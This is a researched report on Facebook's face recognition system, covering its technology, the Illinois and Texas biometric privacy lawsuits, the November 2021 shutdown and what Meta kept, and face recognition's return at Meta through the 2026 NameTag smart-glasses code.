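# Facebook's 2021 shutdown of face recognition

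## Face tagging on Facebook and the Illinois lawsuit, 2010 to early 2021

In November 2021 Meta, called Facebook until 28 October, switched off the system that recognised people in photos on its social network and said it would delete more than a billion of the system's face records. People who think AI companies could choose to give up a capability cite the shutdown as a precedent, because a very large company dropped a working system it had offered to the public for more than ten years. How voluntary the shutdown was depends partly on what courts and regulators had already made the company change.

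Facebook's face recognition system grew out of photo tagging. A user who posts a picture can "tag" a friend in it, which attaches the friend's name and a link to the friend's profile. Facebook notifies the friend, who can remove the tag. In 2010 Facebook began to suggest the names itself, in a feature called Tag Suggestions.

### How a face became a name

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, heard the appeal in the Illinois lawsuit, *Patel v. Facebook, Inc* (2019). Judge Sandra Ikuta's opinion for the court described how face tagging worked. When a user uploaded a photo, software scanned it for faces. For each face, it extracted features that tell one person from another, such as the distances between eyes, nose and ears, and turned them into a "face signature". It then compared the signature with a database of stored face templates. If one matched,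 Facebook might suggest tagging that person.

The trial judge, James Donato, had explained the mechanics in more detail in an April 2018 order. After the software finds a face, it aligns the face to a standard size and orientation, then computes a signature, which is a string of numbers for that one image. A face template, or faceprint, is also a string of numbers, but the software computes it from a user's photos, and it marks the boundary between that user's signatures and everyone else's. To match a face, the software checks whether a new signature falls inside somebody's boundary. Facebook told the court that it kept only the templates and threw the signatures away, which the plaintiffs did not dispute. It made a template for any user who had been tagged in at least one photo, had not opted out, and met some other criteria.

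Facebook estimated that its software found 90% of the faces in photos and aligned 85% of those, so it created signatures for roughly 76% of all faces. In 2014 Facebook could match about 67% of detected faces to a user, and Donato noted that the rate had risen since.

Searching many templates this way to find out who a face belongs to is called identification. Verification is the narrower task of checking a face against one claimed identity, as a phone does when it unlocks.

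This process involves the photo a user uploaded, a template and a recognition model. The template is a set of numbers describing one person's face, and the recognition model is the trained neural network that turns a face image into numbers. A company can delete any one of these and keep the others. If it deletes its templates but keeps the photos, the tags and the model, it can compute the templates again.

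### DeepFace

Taigman, Yang and colleagues described Facebook's best-known recognition model in *DeepFace* (2014). The model used the same four steps that Donato later listed: detect, align, represent and classify. They trained the network on 4.4 million labelled face images from Facebook of 4,030 people, with 800 to 1,200 images of each. The network had nine layers and more than 120 million parameters.

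Much of the gain came from alignment. Before a face reached the network, software located 67 points on it, fitted them to a generic three-dimensional head and warped the picture so that the face pointed straight ahead. Accuracy fell to 94.3% with two-dimensional alignment and to 87.9% with none.

During training, the network computed a score *o_k* for each person *k* in the training set. A standard formula, *p_k* = exp(*o_k*) / Σ_h exp(*o_h*), turned the scores into probabilities, and training adjusted the parameters to make −log *p_k* small for the correct person. The researchers then removed the final naming layer and used the output of the layer below it as a description of the face. They could compare two photos by taking the inner product of their normalised descriptions. A high value meant that the photos probably showed the same person.

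Without its naming layer, the model could describe the face of someone who had never appeared in its training data. The main test of this was Labeled Faces in the Wild, then the standard benchmark, which consists of 6,000 pairs of celebrity photos. The task is to say whether each pair shows one person or two. Taigman and colleagues checked by name that none of the celebrities appeared in the training set. A single network using the plain inner product got 95.92% right. A combination of several networks, with some extra training on the benchmark's own examples, reached 97.35%, compared with 97.53% for humans looking at cropped faces.

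That near-human figure is for verification, which means judging whether two photos show the same person. When the network had to pick the right person out of the roughly 4,000 it had trained on, it was wrong 8.7% of the time. Later systems long ago surpassed both results, but this one already needed little computing power. The whole process took 0.33 seconds per image on one core of an ordinary 2.2 GHz processor. Ikuta estimated that hundreds of millions of photos were uploaded to Facebook each day. At 300 million photos with one face in each, the work would require about 1,150 such cores running around the clock, which is not much for a company with nine data centres.

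### Off in Europe, on elsewhere

At first, Tag Suggestions was on unless the user opted out. Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, dates its start to December 2010, while Donato's 2018 order gives 7 June 2011. The later date may be that of the wider release, since Silicon UK, a technology news site, places the rollout outside the United States in the same month. Facebook did not tell users there about the rollout. In 2012 it bought Face.com, the company that had developed the technology.

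European regulators objected first. Facebook's Irish subsidiary was responsible for all users outside the United States and Canada, so the Irish Data Protection Commissioner was its main European regulator. The Commissioner's office audited the company in 2011 and concluded that Facebook should have handled the opt-out launch "in a more appropriate manner", according to Out-Law News' *Facebook agrees to delete facial recognition image 'templates'*. Facebook offered to notify users up to three times about their settings, which satisfied the Irish office but not other European regulators. The EU's committee of data protection authorities said in 2012 that a site needs a person's informed consent before it suggests that person's name to others. It allowed a site to process a face briefly to check whether the person had consented, provided the site deleted the data immediately afterwards. That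 August, the Hamburg authority reopened its own investigation and demanded opt-in consent for stored templates.

Facebook agreed in September 2012 to withdraw the feature in the EU. It had already turned it off for new users there, and it promised to delete existing users' templates by 15 October. Silicon Republic, an Irish news site, quoted the company as hoping to offer "this great tool to European users once again". According to EDRi's *Facebook gives up its face recognition feature in EU* (2012), the Commissioner, Billy Hawkes, required Facebook to agree with his office on how to collect consent before it could do so.

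In February 2013 the Irish and Hamburg regulators separately confirmed that Facebook had deleted its EU facial recognition data, after reading parts of its source code, according to Computerworld's *Facebook deleted all EU facial recognition data, regulators confirm*. The Hamburg official, Ulrich Kühn, said that Facebook had at first sent code without explaining what it was, and he vouched only for the German part of the deletion. Facebook had also suspended the feature in the United States during 2012, and switched it back on there about a week before the regulators spoke.

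In April 2018, shortly before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, Facebook was asking users to review their privacy choices. *Complying With New Privacy Laws and Offering New Privacy Protections to Everyone* (Egan and Beringer, 2018) announced that, as part of this review, people in the EU and Canada could now choose to turn face recognition on. The first withdrawal had therefore lasted about five and a half years. The regulators got real deletion and, when the feature returned, the opt-in consent they had asked for, but not a permanent end to the feature, which the 2012 commitment had never promised. Users elsewhere still had to opt out, as the Canadian law firm McMillan pointed out in *Recent Privacy Concerns Call for Increased Transparency and Control*.

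*Managing Your Identity on Facebook With Face Recognition Technology* (Quiñonero Candela, 2017) announced tools that used the technology behind tag suggestions to find photos in which a user appeared but was not tagged, and to warn users when someone else might be using their face as a profile picture. A new Face Recognition setting controlled both these tools and tag suggestions. Facebook gave it to some users in December 2017 and left others with the old Tag Suggestions setting.

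Consumer Reports found in spring 2019 that users without the new setting had no obvious way to turn face recognition off. Facebook replied that the old setting did the same job, though this wasn't stated anywhere on the site. Consumer Reports complained to the regulators, and later recalled in *CR applauds Facebook for eliminating use of controversial facial recognition technology* that Facebook's privacy policy had presented the feature as opt-in when it was on by default for many people. According to the World Privacy Forum's *Highlights of the FTC and DOJ Facebook complaint and order*, a US Department of Justice official similarly said that Facebook had deceived Americans about when face recognition was active on their accounts.

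He was speaking about a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) was filed in court on 24 July 2019, and a judge entered it in April 2020. According to a summary by the legal publisher JD Supra, its face recognition clause required Facebook to delete templates within 90 days unless the person explicitly consented after Facebook clearly disclosed how it might use them. JD Supra's summary applies the clause to every template, but a later FTC proposal to revise the order defines the affected users chiefly as those with the Tag Suggestions setting. The narrower reading fits better with the billion templates that still existed in 2021.

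In September 2019, Facebook announced in *An Update About Face Recognition on Facebook* (Narayanan, 2019) that it was retiring the Tag Suggestions setting worldwide. New users, and those who still had the old setting, would get the Face Recognition setting, which would stay off unless they turned it on. Some news outlets reported that face recognition was now opt-in for everybody. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, replied that the announcement did not go that far. It said Facebook had already moved many and perhaps most of its users to the new setting in December 2017, and nothing changed for them.

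### The Illinois case

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, or BIPA, went further than any of this. It is based on the idea that people cannot replace their faces the way they can replace a compromised social security number. Before a private company collects a "biometric identifier", which includes a scan of face geometry, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, which must happen within three years of the person's last dealings with the company. Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue for $1,000 if it was negligent or $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless, or for their actual loss if that is higher.

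Three Illinois users, Nimesh Patel, Adam Pezen and Carlo Licata, sued Facebook in 2015. They said it had made templates of their faces without written notice, a release or a published schedule for destroying the templates. Their suits began in Illinois and moved to the federal district court in northern California, where Judge Donato heard them together. Facebook argued that its user agreement put the dispute under California law. After a hearing on the question, Donato applied Illinois law.

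The longest fight was over standing. A US federal court can hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury, and in 2016 the Supreme Court held in *Spokeo v. Robins* that breaking a statute does not always cause one. Facebook moved to dismiss the case in June 2016, arguing that the plaintiffs could point to no "real-world harms", such as trouble at work or even anxiety. Donato rejected this in February 2018. He reasoned that notice and consent give people the power to say no, so a company that collects the data without asking has already done the harm the legislature wanted to prevent. He set aside two earlier BIPA cases that had gone the other way because the people in them knew they were being scanned. In one, customers put a finger on a scanner to rent a locker; in the other, players spent about fifteen minutes close to a camera, slowly turning their heads, to put their faces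 into a basketball game.

Ikuta and two other judges upheld the district judge's ruling in August 2019. Her opinion relies more than his on what a template makes possible. Once Facebook has a template of someone's face, she wrote, it can identify that person in any photo uploaded to the site and work out who they were with and when they were at a particular place. She thought a template could probably also identify someone in a street surveillance photo. This last point was conjecture about future uses, and the court was deciding only whether the plaintiffs could sue if their allegations were true. Earlier that year, the Illinois Supreme Court had interpreted BIPA the same way in another case, holding that a person needs no injury beyond the violation to sue.

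How the software worked also determined who could be in the class. The plaintiffs first proposed all Facebook users living in Illinois whose face appeared in a photo uploaded from the state. Donato refused because about 24% of faces never produced a signature and Facebook kept no signatures, so nobody could establish whose data it had taken from which photo. Facebook did keep templates, so the class became Facebook users in Illinois for whom the company had created and stored a template after 7 June 2011.

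The US Supreme Court declined to hear Facebook's appeal, and three days before a conference to set the trial date, the two sides announced a deal in which Facebook would pay $550 million. Donato refused to approve it because he thought the discount on the statutory damages was too steep and the releases from future claims were too broad. He also wanted a better way of notifying people and doubted that the deal required Facebook to change much. The parties came back with $650 million and a narrower release, which left users free to sue Instagram, WhatsApp and Oculus. Donato gave final approval on 26 February 2021 in *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021), under which each claimant would receive at least $345.

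### The price and the terms

The $650 million settlement was small compared with the damages Facebook could have faced. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, put the number of users affected by the settlement at about 1.6 million, evidently those who filed claims. Donato gave the claims rate as roughly 22%, far above the 4% to 9% usual in consumer cases, which implies a class of about 7.3 million people. Damages would have totaled about $7.3 billion at $1,000 each or $36 billion at $5,000 each, so the settlement was 9% of the lower sum and under 2% of the higher. Other estimates were in the same range. The *Journal of Law, Technology and the Internet* called the case a $35 billion class action. Class members who objected to the deal valued the case at $1.88 billion, assuming a 15% chance of winning, which implies about $12.5 billion at stake.

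Donato dismissed that 15% as a number out of thin air. He did think the class might well lose, because a jury would have had to settle four disputes of fact, and he warned that losing on any of the contested issues would leave the class with nothing:

- whether BIPA reached Facebook's servers, which stood outside Illinois;
- whether the software scanned "face geometry" at all, or only used photographs, which the statute exempts;
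- whether users had in fact consented;
- whether Facebook had believed in good faith that it was complying, in which case it had been neither reckless nor negligent.

The law of standing could also have changed. Facebook was still contesting it in February 2021, when it cited this settlement in a Supreme Court brief in an unrelated case. A verdict in the billions might also have exceeded constitutional limits on damages out of proportion to the harm. The $7 billion and $36 billion figures are therefore the most Facebook could have owed at the two rates, well above what it should have expected to pay. They were still large enough to make a trial frightening, and the same rates would have applied to any new template made without consent.

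Facebook also agreed to conduct terms, which matter more for what came later. It had to set Face Recognition to "off" for all users who had not affirmatively opted in or consented to biometric scans. It also had to delete class members' stored templates unless they gave express consent after a separate disclosure of how Facebook would use the templates, and to delete the template of any class member who had been inactive on Facebook for three years. The deletion terms covered only the Illinois class, but Facebook's product manager for face recognition testified that the opt-in default would be "global", which closed the gap EFF had found in the 2019 announcement.

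Facebook said the settlement let it "move past this matter". The terms did not require Facebook to end the feature. It could keep the recognition model and continue making face templates of anyone who consented, in Illinois or elsewhere.

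## The shutdown of November 2021: what ended and what Meta kept

On 2 November 2021, Jerome Pesenti, Meta's vice president of artificial intelligence, announced in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* that the company would shut down Facebook's Face Recognition system over the coming weeks and delete the templates it used. Facebook would stop recognising even the users who had consented. The announcement came five days after Facebook renamed itself Meta and about eight months after Judge Donato approved the Illinois settlement.

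### What ended

Facebook would no longer recognise people automatically in photos, videos or Memories, the feature that shows users their old posts. It would stop suggesting tags and stop alerting users when they appeared in a picture someone else had posted. Some users lost a privacy tool, since the alerts had helped them find untagged photos of themselves. The Face Recognition setting would also disappear, so nobody could opt in again.

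Meta said it would delete more than a billion people's templates. Pesenti wrote that more than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in. *Facebook to shut down face-recognition system, delete data* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2021) put that at about 640 million people. The remaining 360 million or more templates must have belonged to people who used Facebook less than daily. The one-third share may show that many users disliked the feature, as the technology blog Techdirt inferred in *Surprising, But Important*, but the setting had also been off by default for new users since 2019, and many people never change a default.

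Pesenti wrote most about what blind and visually impaired users would lose. Facebook's automatic alt text, which describes pictures for people who cannot see them, had used face recognition to tell these users when they or a friend were in a photo. After the shutdown, it could still count the people in a photo but could not name them. Pesenti admitted that the descriptions had named people in about 4% of photos.

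The shutdown removed names from the descriptions of one photo in twenty-five. These photos showed the user or a friend, and they are probably the ones a user most wants described. Pesenti's examples were a high school friend and a former colleague. Meta could not easily have kept only this service. To name a friend in a photo, the software needs that friend's template, so Meta would have had to keep templates for the friends of every blind user and go on scanning the photos those users saw.

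### What Meta kept

Meta kept DeepFace, its recognition model. The New York Times, as quoted by Techdirt, reported that Meta would delete the templates by December but not the model. Jason Grosse, a Meta spokesman, told the newspaper that the company had not ruled out face recognition in future products. *Why Facebook Shutting Down Its Old Facial Recognition System Doesn’t Matter* reports that Meta declined to answer when BuzzFeed News asked how it was still using the model.

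Meta also kept the photos. The Next Web (2021) pointed out that nothing in the announcement suggested Meta would delete any images. Pesenti encouraged users to keep tagging one another by hand, which would add to the tagged pictures Facebook had used to build its templates.

Pesenti also listed some uses of face recognition that Meta planned to keep working on: letting people back into a locked account, checking their identity for financial products and unlocking a personal device. All three are verification rather than identification. He described the change as a move from "broad identification" to "narrower forms of personal authentication".

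He called this move company-wide, but the specific commitments all concerned Facebook itself. Tech Brew's *Facebook shut down its facial-recognition tech, but left Meta’s door open* pointed out the careful wording on the day of the announcement. Within a week, Grosse confirmed to a Vox reporter that the commitment did not extend to Meta's metaverse products, meaning its virtual and augmented reality devices and software, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook isn’t shutting down its facial recognition system after all*. Meta told BuzzFeed News that its Oculus headsets did not currently process biometric data "as defined under applicable law", but would not specify which laws it meant.

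Pesenti promised that Meta would "continue to be public about intended use" of face recognition in future, and about how people could control these systems and their data. He also praised face recognition that runs "privately on a person's own devices", and gave unlocking smartphones as the usual example.

That example is narrower than the principle, since unlocking a phone is only verification. Keeping the data on the device limits who else can access it, but not how many people the device can recognise. A pair of glasses could hold templates of everyone its wearer knows and identify them without contacting a server. Pesenti wrote that Meta would explore the on-device approach for its "future computing platforms and devices", which left room for an identification feature like NameTag, which Meta later developed for its smart glasses.

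In February 2021, Andrew Bosworth, who ran Facebook's augmented and virtual reality work, told staff at an internal meeting that the company was already assessing whether it could legally offer face recognition on the glasses it planned to release that year. He said that nothing had been decided and that state laws might make it impossible to let people search for others by face, BuzzFeed News reported.

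### Did Meta delete the templates?

The Associated Press asked Facebook how people could verify the deletion and got no immediate answer, O'Brien and Ortutay reported. No regulator or independent auditor appears to have published a check of the deletion since. In 2013, by contrast, Irish and German officials read parts of Facebook's source code before they confirmed that the company had deleted its European templates.

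So Meta's word is the only evidence of the 2021 deletion. There is some reason to believe it, because the company was under an FTC order that came partly out of its misleading statements about face recognition, and a false claim to have deleted a billion templates would have been reckless to publish. But this shows only that Meta had an incentive to tell the truth, and an audit would have been better evidence.

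### What it would cost to make them again

Even if Meta deleted the templates, it could compute new ones because it still had the model and the tagged photos. David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law told BuzzFeed News that nothing stopped the company from deciding to "simply turn it on again later". This report's own rough calculation gives an idea of how little computing this would take; Meta has not published an estimate.

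This estimate of what it would cost Meta to compute templates for a billion people assumes five tagged photos of each. It uses DeepFace's speed from Taigman and colleagues, 0.33 seconds per image on one processor core. The price is the rate that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, listed in 2026 for renting a virtual processor, $0.000011244 a second, or about 4 cents an hour.

- 1 billion people × 5 photos × 0.33 seconds = 1.65 billion seconds, or about 458,000 processor-hours.
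- 1.65 billion seconds × $0.000011244 = about $18,600.

Renting the minimum memory for each processor adds roughly $4,000. With 10,000 processors, the job would take about two days. If Meta used a hundred photos instead of five, the processors would still cost only about $370,000.

The estimate assumes that each photo contains one face, that a rented virtual processor is as fast as the 2014 core, and that Meta's 2021 model needed about as much computing as the published DeepFace. It leaves out storage, moving five billion images around, turning each person's image signatures into a finished template, and the engineers' salaries, which would probably exceed everything else. Even so, the total would probably be far too small to worry Meta.

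Consent law is a much bigger obstacle than the cost of computing. BIPA, the FTC order and European law each require Meta to get consent from the people they cover before it makes new templates. Damages for two dozen people at BIPA's lower rate would exceed the whole computing bill. Brody was right about the technology, but Meta could not lawfully switch the old system back on without asking everyone for consent again.

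Meta could easily replace the templates it deleted, but not the users' permissions. Facebook had collected those over several years from people who were already using the feature, and Meta gave them up when it abolished the setting, so a future version would have to start with no users.

Deletion also protected people regardless of the model, because thieves cannot steal a database that no longer exists and police cannot demand it. Kirsten Martin, a professor of technology ethics at the University of Notre Dame, told Business Insider that the store of biometric data had been a vulnerability for Meta, according to the university's *In the Press* (2021).

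### How far the law had already pushed

Whether the shutdown was voluntary depends on how much of it the law already required. It is fairly easy to compare the shutdown with the terms of the Illinois settlement, which are set out in the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

| | What the settlement required | What Meta did in November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Users who had not consented | Turn the setting off; delete the templates of Illinois class members | Nothing further, since by its account they had no templates |
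| Users who had consented | Nothing, unless they were class members inactive for three years | Ended the feature and said it would delete their templates |
| Recognition model | Nothing | Kept it |
| Photos and manual tags | Nothing | Kept them |

The second row shows where Meta went beyond its obligations. Nobody had ordered it to stop recognising the more than one billion people who, by Pesenti's count, wanted to be recognised, so in that narrow sense the shutdown was voluntary.

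Facebook was also under legal pressure. It had spent six years in the Illinois litigation and $650 million to end it. The shutdown was still the company's choice, but the case had made the alternatives more expensive. Martin made both points on the same day, according to the University of Notre Dame. She told the Associated Press that the decision was an attempt to do something "good for the user and the company", and she told CNN that it was "a good example of regulatory pressure".

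### Why Meta did it

Pesenti's stated reason was that the useful applications had to be weighed against "growing societal concerns", especially while regulators had yet to provide clear rules. These concerns had some basis. O'Brien and Ortutay listed studies showing that face recognition worked less well for some races, sexes and ages, and public alarm at China's use of it to watch a Muslim minority. In 2020 Facebook itself had demanded that Clearview AI, a start-up that works with police, stop harvesting Facebook users' pictures to identify them.

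This is a weak explanation of the timing. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, had first complained to the FTC about the feature in 2011, and its lawyer John Davisson called the shutdown "far, far too late". Facebook had also resisted the rules whose absence Pesenti regretted. Tech Brew cited a 2017 Slate report in which a source compared the company's efforts against state face recognition laws to those of the NRA, the American gun lobby. The new American restrictions of 2021 mostly covered government use, so they would not have affected photo tagging.

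Pesenti did not mention lawsuits, but several facts suggest that they mattered. The settlement did not cover Instagram, and Biometric Update's *After final approval in $650M biometric data privacy suit, Facebook seeks arbitration* reported that by March 2021 Facebook was trying to move a dispute over Instagram into private arbitration. Bosworth's remarks to staff in February 2021 show that senior executives were considering state privacy law when they planned new products.

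Opt-in also could not remove one legal risk. To find the consenting users in a photo, the software had to examine the other faces, including those of people who had never joined Facebook or had refused the feature. Pesenti described this step as an attempt to "evaluate the faces in a photo" and match them with a database. People who had never seen the setting could not have agreed to it, so each new photo carried some risk of a claim. Shutting down the system would have stopped Meta's legal exposure from growing, though it would not have protected the company from suits over past scans. It is an inference that Meta reasoned this way.

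Techdirt disagreed with the legal explanation. It argued that Facebook could easily have carried on, because face recognition was "barely on the radar" compared with the other regulatory pressures on the company. That is plausible for regulators in late 2021, but less convincing for BIPA, which lets individuals sue without waiting for a regulator to act.

The company's reputation was also suffering. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had leaked the internal documents known as the Facebook Papers, which showed that the company knew of harms from its products and often did little about them. O'Brien and Ortutay called it perhaps the biggest public relations crisis in the company's history. The company renamed itself Meta on 28 October and announced the shutdown on 2 November. An academic writing in The Conversation called the announcement a "convenient distraction" from Haugen's testimony.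 Jay Edelson, whose firm had brought the Illinois suit, also remarked on the timing. He told Bryant, in *Facebook to close its facial recognition system*, that Facebook had learned that trading on biometric data "is bad for branding".

The only public evidence for this explanation is the timing of the announcement. The explanation accounts for why Meta announced the shutdown that week, but a company looking for good publicity could have chosen something easier to reverse than deleting a billion people's templates. The crisis may well have set the date of a decision that Meta was making for other reasons.

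The decision was probably easier because the feature was worth little to Meta. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that thought the outcry overblown, told S&P Global Market Intelligence (2021) that the technology "mostly helped people tag their friends in photos". Users could still do that by hand. Facebook's photo collection had once made it a leader in computer vision, but by 2021 the company had moved many of its research teams in that field to augmented reality, according to O'Brien and Ortutay. Meta has not said what the feature earned, so its low value is also an inference, though Pesenti listed convenience and accessibility among the losses and never mentioned revenue.

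Ari Waldman, a professor of law and computer science at Northeastern University, called the announcement "yet another example of Facebook misdirection", because Meta was deleting the scans but keeping the tool that made them, for use in the metaverse. In his view, the company was throwing out data it no longer needed. He compared it to a neighbour who stops playing loud music because he has finished practising, not because anyone complained.

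The comparison fits the model better than the templates. Meta did keep the means to start again, and said so only when reporters asked. But a database of a billion faces, collected with permission, would have been useful for the smart glasses Bosworth was discussing in February, and a company that only wanted to move face recognition to a new product would have had good reason to keep it. Meta seems most likely to have deleted the database because it carried legal risk and had little value. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, took a similar view. He told S&P Global Market Intelligence that the move was a net positive, though perhaps performative given the regulatory pressure on Facebook.

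Waldman's colleague Woodrow Hartzog cared less about the motive. He told Northeastern University that the shutdown helped privacy advocates argue that face recognition is not inevitable and that people can change how they use it. He also thought other companies might "hit the accelerator" and build their own databases of names and faces, since Facebook had left them an opening.

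## Face recognition returns at Meta, 2022 to 2026

On 14 February 2022, about three months after Meta announced the shutdown of its old face recognition system, Texas sued the company over its past use of the system.

### The Texas lawsuit

Texas has had a biometric privacy law, the Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act (CUBI), since 2009. Like BIPA, it requires a company to inform people and get their consent before capturing a record of their face geometry, and to destroy the record within a set time. But only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and for more than a decade none did. Some companies treated the law as no real threat, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *Don't Mess With Texas* (2024).

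Attorney General Ken Paxton accused Meta of capturing Texans' biometric identifiers without informed consent, disclosing them to others and failing to destroy them within a reasonable time. The state charged that the company had built "an Artificial Intelligence empire on the backs of Texans" (Hendrix, 2022, *Texas Attorney General Sues Facebook*). It sought up to $25,000 for each unlawful capture and $10,000 for each deceptive trade practice. Meta said the claims had no merit.

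Texas also asked Meta to keep any relevant data for the investigation, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sues Facebook’s parent company* (2022). Meta had planned to delete the templates by December 2021, so if it kept to that schedule, none were left to preserve.

The suit also challenged how Meta had trained its recognition model, an issue the Illinois settlement had not addressed. According to the law firm Vinson & Elkins' *Texas Biometrics Case Highlights Need for Consent*, Texas alleged that Meta had used biometric data from Facebook and Instagram pictures to train the model, DeepFace. If a court had found the training illegal, Meta might have had to defend its continued use of DeepFace, as well as the templates it said it had deleted.

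No court decided the question, because Meta settled on 30 July 2024 for $1.4 billion, payable over five years, without admitting liability. The Texas Attorney General called it the largest settlement ever obtained from an action brought by a single state. At the statutory maximum of $25,000 per violation, $1.4 billion would cover 56,000 captures. Texas had alleged billions, and even one billion would come to $25 trillion, which no court would have awarded, so the maximum is a poor guide to what Meta risked. The settlement equals a little over three days of Meta's revenue, which was $39.1 billion in the second quarter of 2024.

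Paxton's office said the settlement would "stop the company's practice" of capturing Texans' biometric data without authorisation. As Swift (2024), in *Meta's $1.4 billion settlement with Texas includes biometric safe harbor*, pointed out, Meta had already stopped tag suggestions. The judgment does order Meta not to violate CUBI or the state's deceptive practices law in its handling of biometric data, but Meta had to obey those laws anyway. It does not ban face recognition. Most of its forward-looking terms set out how Meta and the state should deal with new uses of biometric data:

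- Meta may tell the attorney general about a use it is planning or has already begun, and the state then has 30 days to respond.
- If the state does not object, it cannot sue over that use later unless circumstances change materially, for example because the law changes, or it shows that Meta's description was materially false or misleading.
- If Meta says nothing about a use, the state must warn the company and allow 60 days for talks before suing.

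If a use of a recognition model has gone through this process, another clause bars Texas from later arguing that the way Meta processed images, video or audio in training makes its "ongoing use of that model" unlawful. Texas had made much the same argument about DeepFace.

Meta's settlement with Texas gives the company full protection only for what it discloses truthfully, and does not bind Illinois, the FTC or private plaintiffs. Hendrix (2024), in *Meta Settles Texas Biometric Data Lawsuit for $1.4 Billion*, therefore went a little far in thinking the terms made it unlikely that Meta would ever face such an action again. The settlement also does not prove that Meta was planning to identify people again, since the clause would be just as useful for training a chatbot on photos. But Meta negotiated a procedure for using biometric data in future less than three years after it cited uncertain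 rules as a reason to shut down face recognition.

### Checks on scam adverts and locked accounts

Pesenti had also promised that Meta would be public about how it was living up to its "responsible innovation framework". In September 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, the group most closely associated with the framework. The team's roughly two dozen engineers, ethicists and others had examined the possible harms of new products. Meta said that most of them would do similar work elsewhere in the company, so reviews may have continued.

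Face recognition returned to Facebook and Instagram in October 2024, when Meta announced two tests. The first targeted "celeb-bait", scam adverts that use a famous person's picture to win trust. When Meta's systems flag an advert as a possible scam of this kind, they compare the faces in it with the celebrity's profile pictures on Facebook and Instagram. If a face matches and Meta confirms the scam, it blocks the advert. Meta said it would delete the facial data from the advert immediately, whether or not it found a match.

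The second test was for people locked out of their accounts. The user recorded a video selfie, and software compared the face with the account's profile pictures. Meta said it would delete this facial data immediately too.

Reuters reported that Meta would automatically enrol about 50,000 public figures in the scam advert trial and let them opt out. The trial excluded Britain, the European Union, South Korea, Texas and Illinois, where Meta lacked regulatory clearance. In March 2025 Meta extended both checks to Britain and the EU, where public figures had to opt in to the advert check. Tag suggestions had also required Europeans to opt in, while most other people were included unless they opted out.

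Both checks are consistent with the 2021 announcement. Pesenti had listed account recovery as a use, and it is plain verification. The advert check is also verification if the software compares the face only with a celebrity already identified as a likely match, but it is a search if the software compares the face with all the tens of thousands of people enrolled. Even a search would cover only public figures, and Pesenti had mentioned preventing fraud and impersonation as a good use. Meta also announced both checks before the wider rollout and explained what it would delete, as it had promised.

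### Identifying strangers without Meta's help

Around the start of October 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed that Meta's glasses could already be used to identify strangers. Their project, I-XRAY, combined the glasses with services that anybody could use:

1. The glasses streamed video to Instagram, and a program on a computer watched the stream for faces.
2. The program sent each face to PimEyes, a search engine that finds other pictures of the same face on the public web.
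3. A language model read the pages where those pictures appeared and worked out the person's name.
4. The program looked the name up on people-search sites, which could supply a home address and phone number, and sent the results to the students' phone.

The students tried it on classmates and on strangers in public, and did not release the code. Meta replied that its glasses had no face recognition and that the students' software would work with photos from any camera.

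Meta was right about that. PimEyes had its own index and did not need DeepFace or Facebook's templates, so the 2021 shutdown kept one very large database out of use without making it much harder for a determined person to identify a stranger. I-XRAY did take some skill to assemble, though, and it depended on pictures that PimEyes could find on the open web. A feature built into the glasses would have given the same ability to people who would never have built such a system themselves.

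### NameTag

Facebook tried to include face recognition in the first version of its Ray-Ban glasses in 2021 but dropped the plan because of technical difficulties and ethical questions, according to Biometric Update (2026).

On 13 February 2026 The New York Times reported, citing internal documents, that Meta was working on face recognition again and might launch it that year. The feature, called NameTag internally, would let wearers of Meta's smart glasses identify people and get information about them through its AI assistant. One document described releasing it at a conference for the blind before offering it to the public. Blind users had an obvious use for the feature, since by Pesenti's account they had lost the most from the 2021 shutdown. They were also a sympathetic audience for a product that critics were bound to attack.

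Reality Labs, the division that makes the glasses, wrote in a memo that Meta would launch the feature "during a dynamic political environment", when the groups likely to attack it would be busy with other concerns. Weeks reports in *Meta’s plan to launch facial recognition while we’re distracted* that Meta told the newspaper it was still considering its options and would take "a thoughtful approach if and before we roll anything out".

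On the day of the report, the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked the FTC and state enforcers to investigate and block the plan (EPIC, 2026). Biometric Update's *Meta urged to halt facial recognition glasses rollout, disclose law enforcement ties* reports that in April more than 70 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union, called on Meta to "immediately halt and publicly disavow" it. Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy* quotes another of Meta's replies: "Our competitors offer this type of face-recognition product; we do not."

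On 4 June 2026 WIRED reported that Meta had been adding parts of NameTag, its face recognition feature, since January to Meta AI, the phone app that accompanies its Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses. The app contained most of the software the feature needed, but users could not turn it on. Android Authority put the app's downloads at more than 50 million.

The process resembled the one Facebook had used for photo tagging. One model detected faces in the camera's view, another cropped them and a third turned each into a faceprint. The app would then compare the faceprint with a database on the phone and show a "Person recognised" alert if it found a match. It would also index and store unrecognised faces for later processing, according to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026).

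EFF confirmed that the code was there by static analysis (examining a program without running it) and found that each faceprint consisted of 2,048 numbers. Another researcher got the system to work by connecting a phone to a computer in debug mode and adding a face to the database by hand. The glasses then detected that face when it came into view. This test showed that the software could recognise someone, but not that the app had been scanning bystanders for ordinary users.

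The size of a faceprint would also have limited whom NameTag could recognise. If each number takes up four bytes, a common format, one faceprint is about 8 kilobytes. Any modern phone can hold ten thousand faceprints, which would need about 82 megabytes, but no phone can hold the roughly 8 terabytes needed for a billion. Somebody would therefore have had to choose which faces went onto each phone. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta faces backlash after facial recognition code found in smart glasses app* (2026), Meta had set up the database to receive updates from the company, so Meta could have made at least part of that choice.

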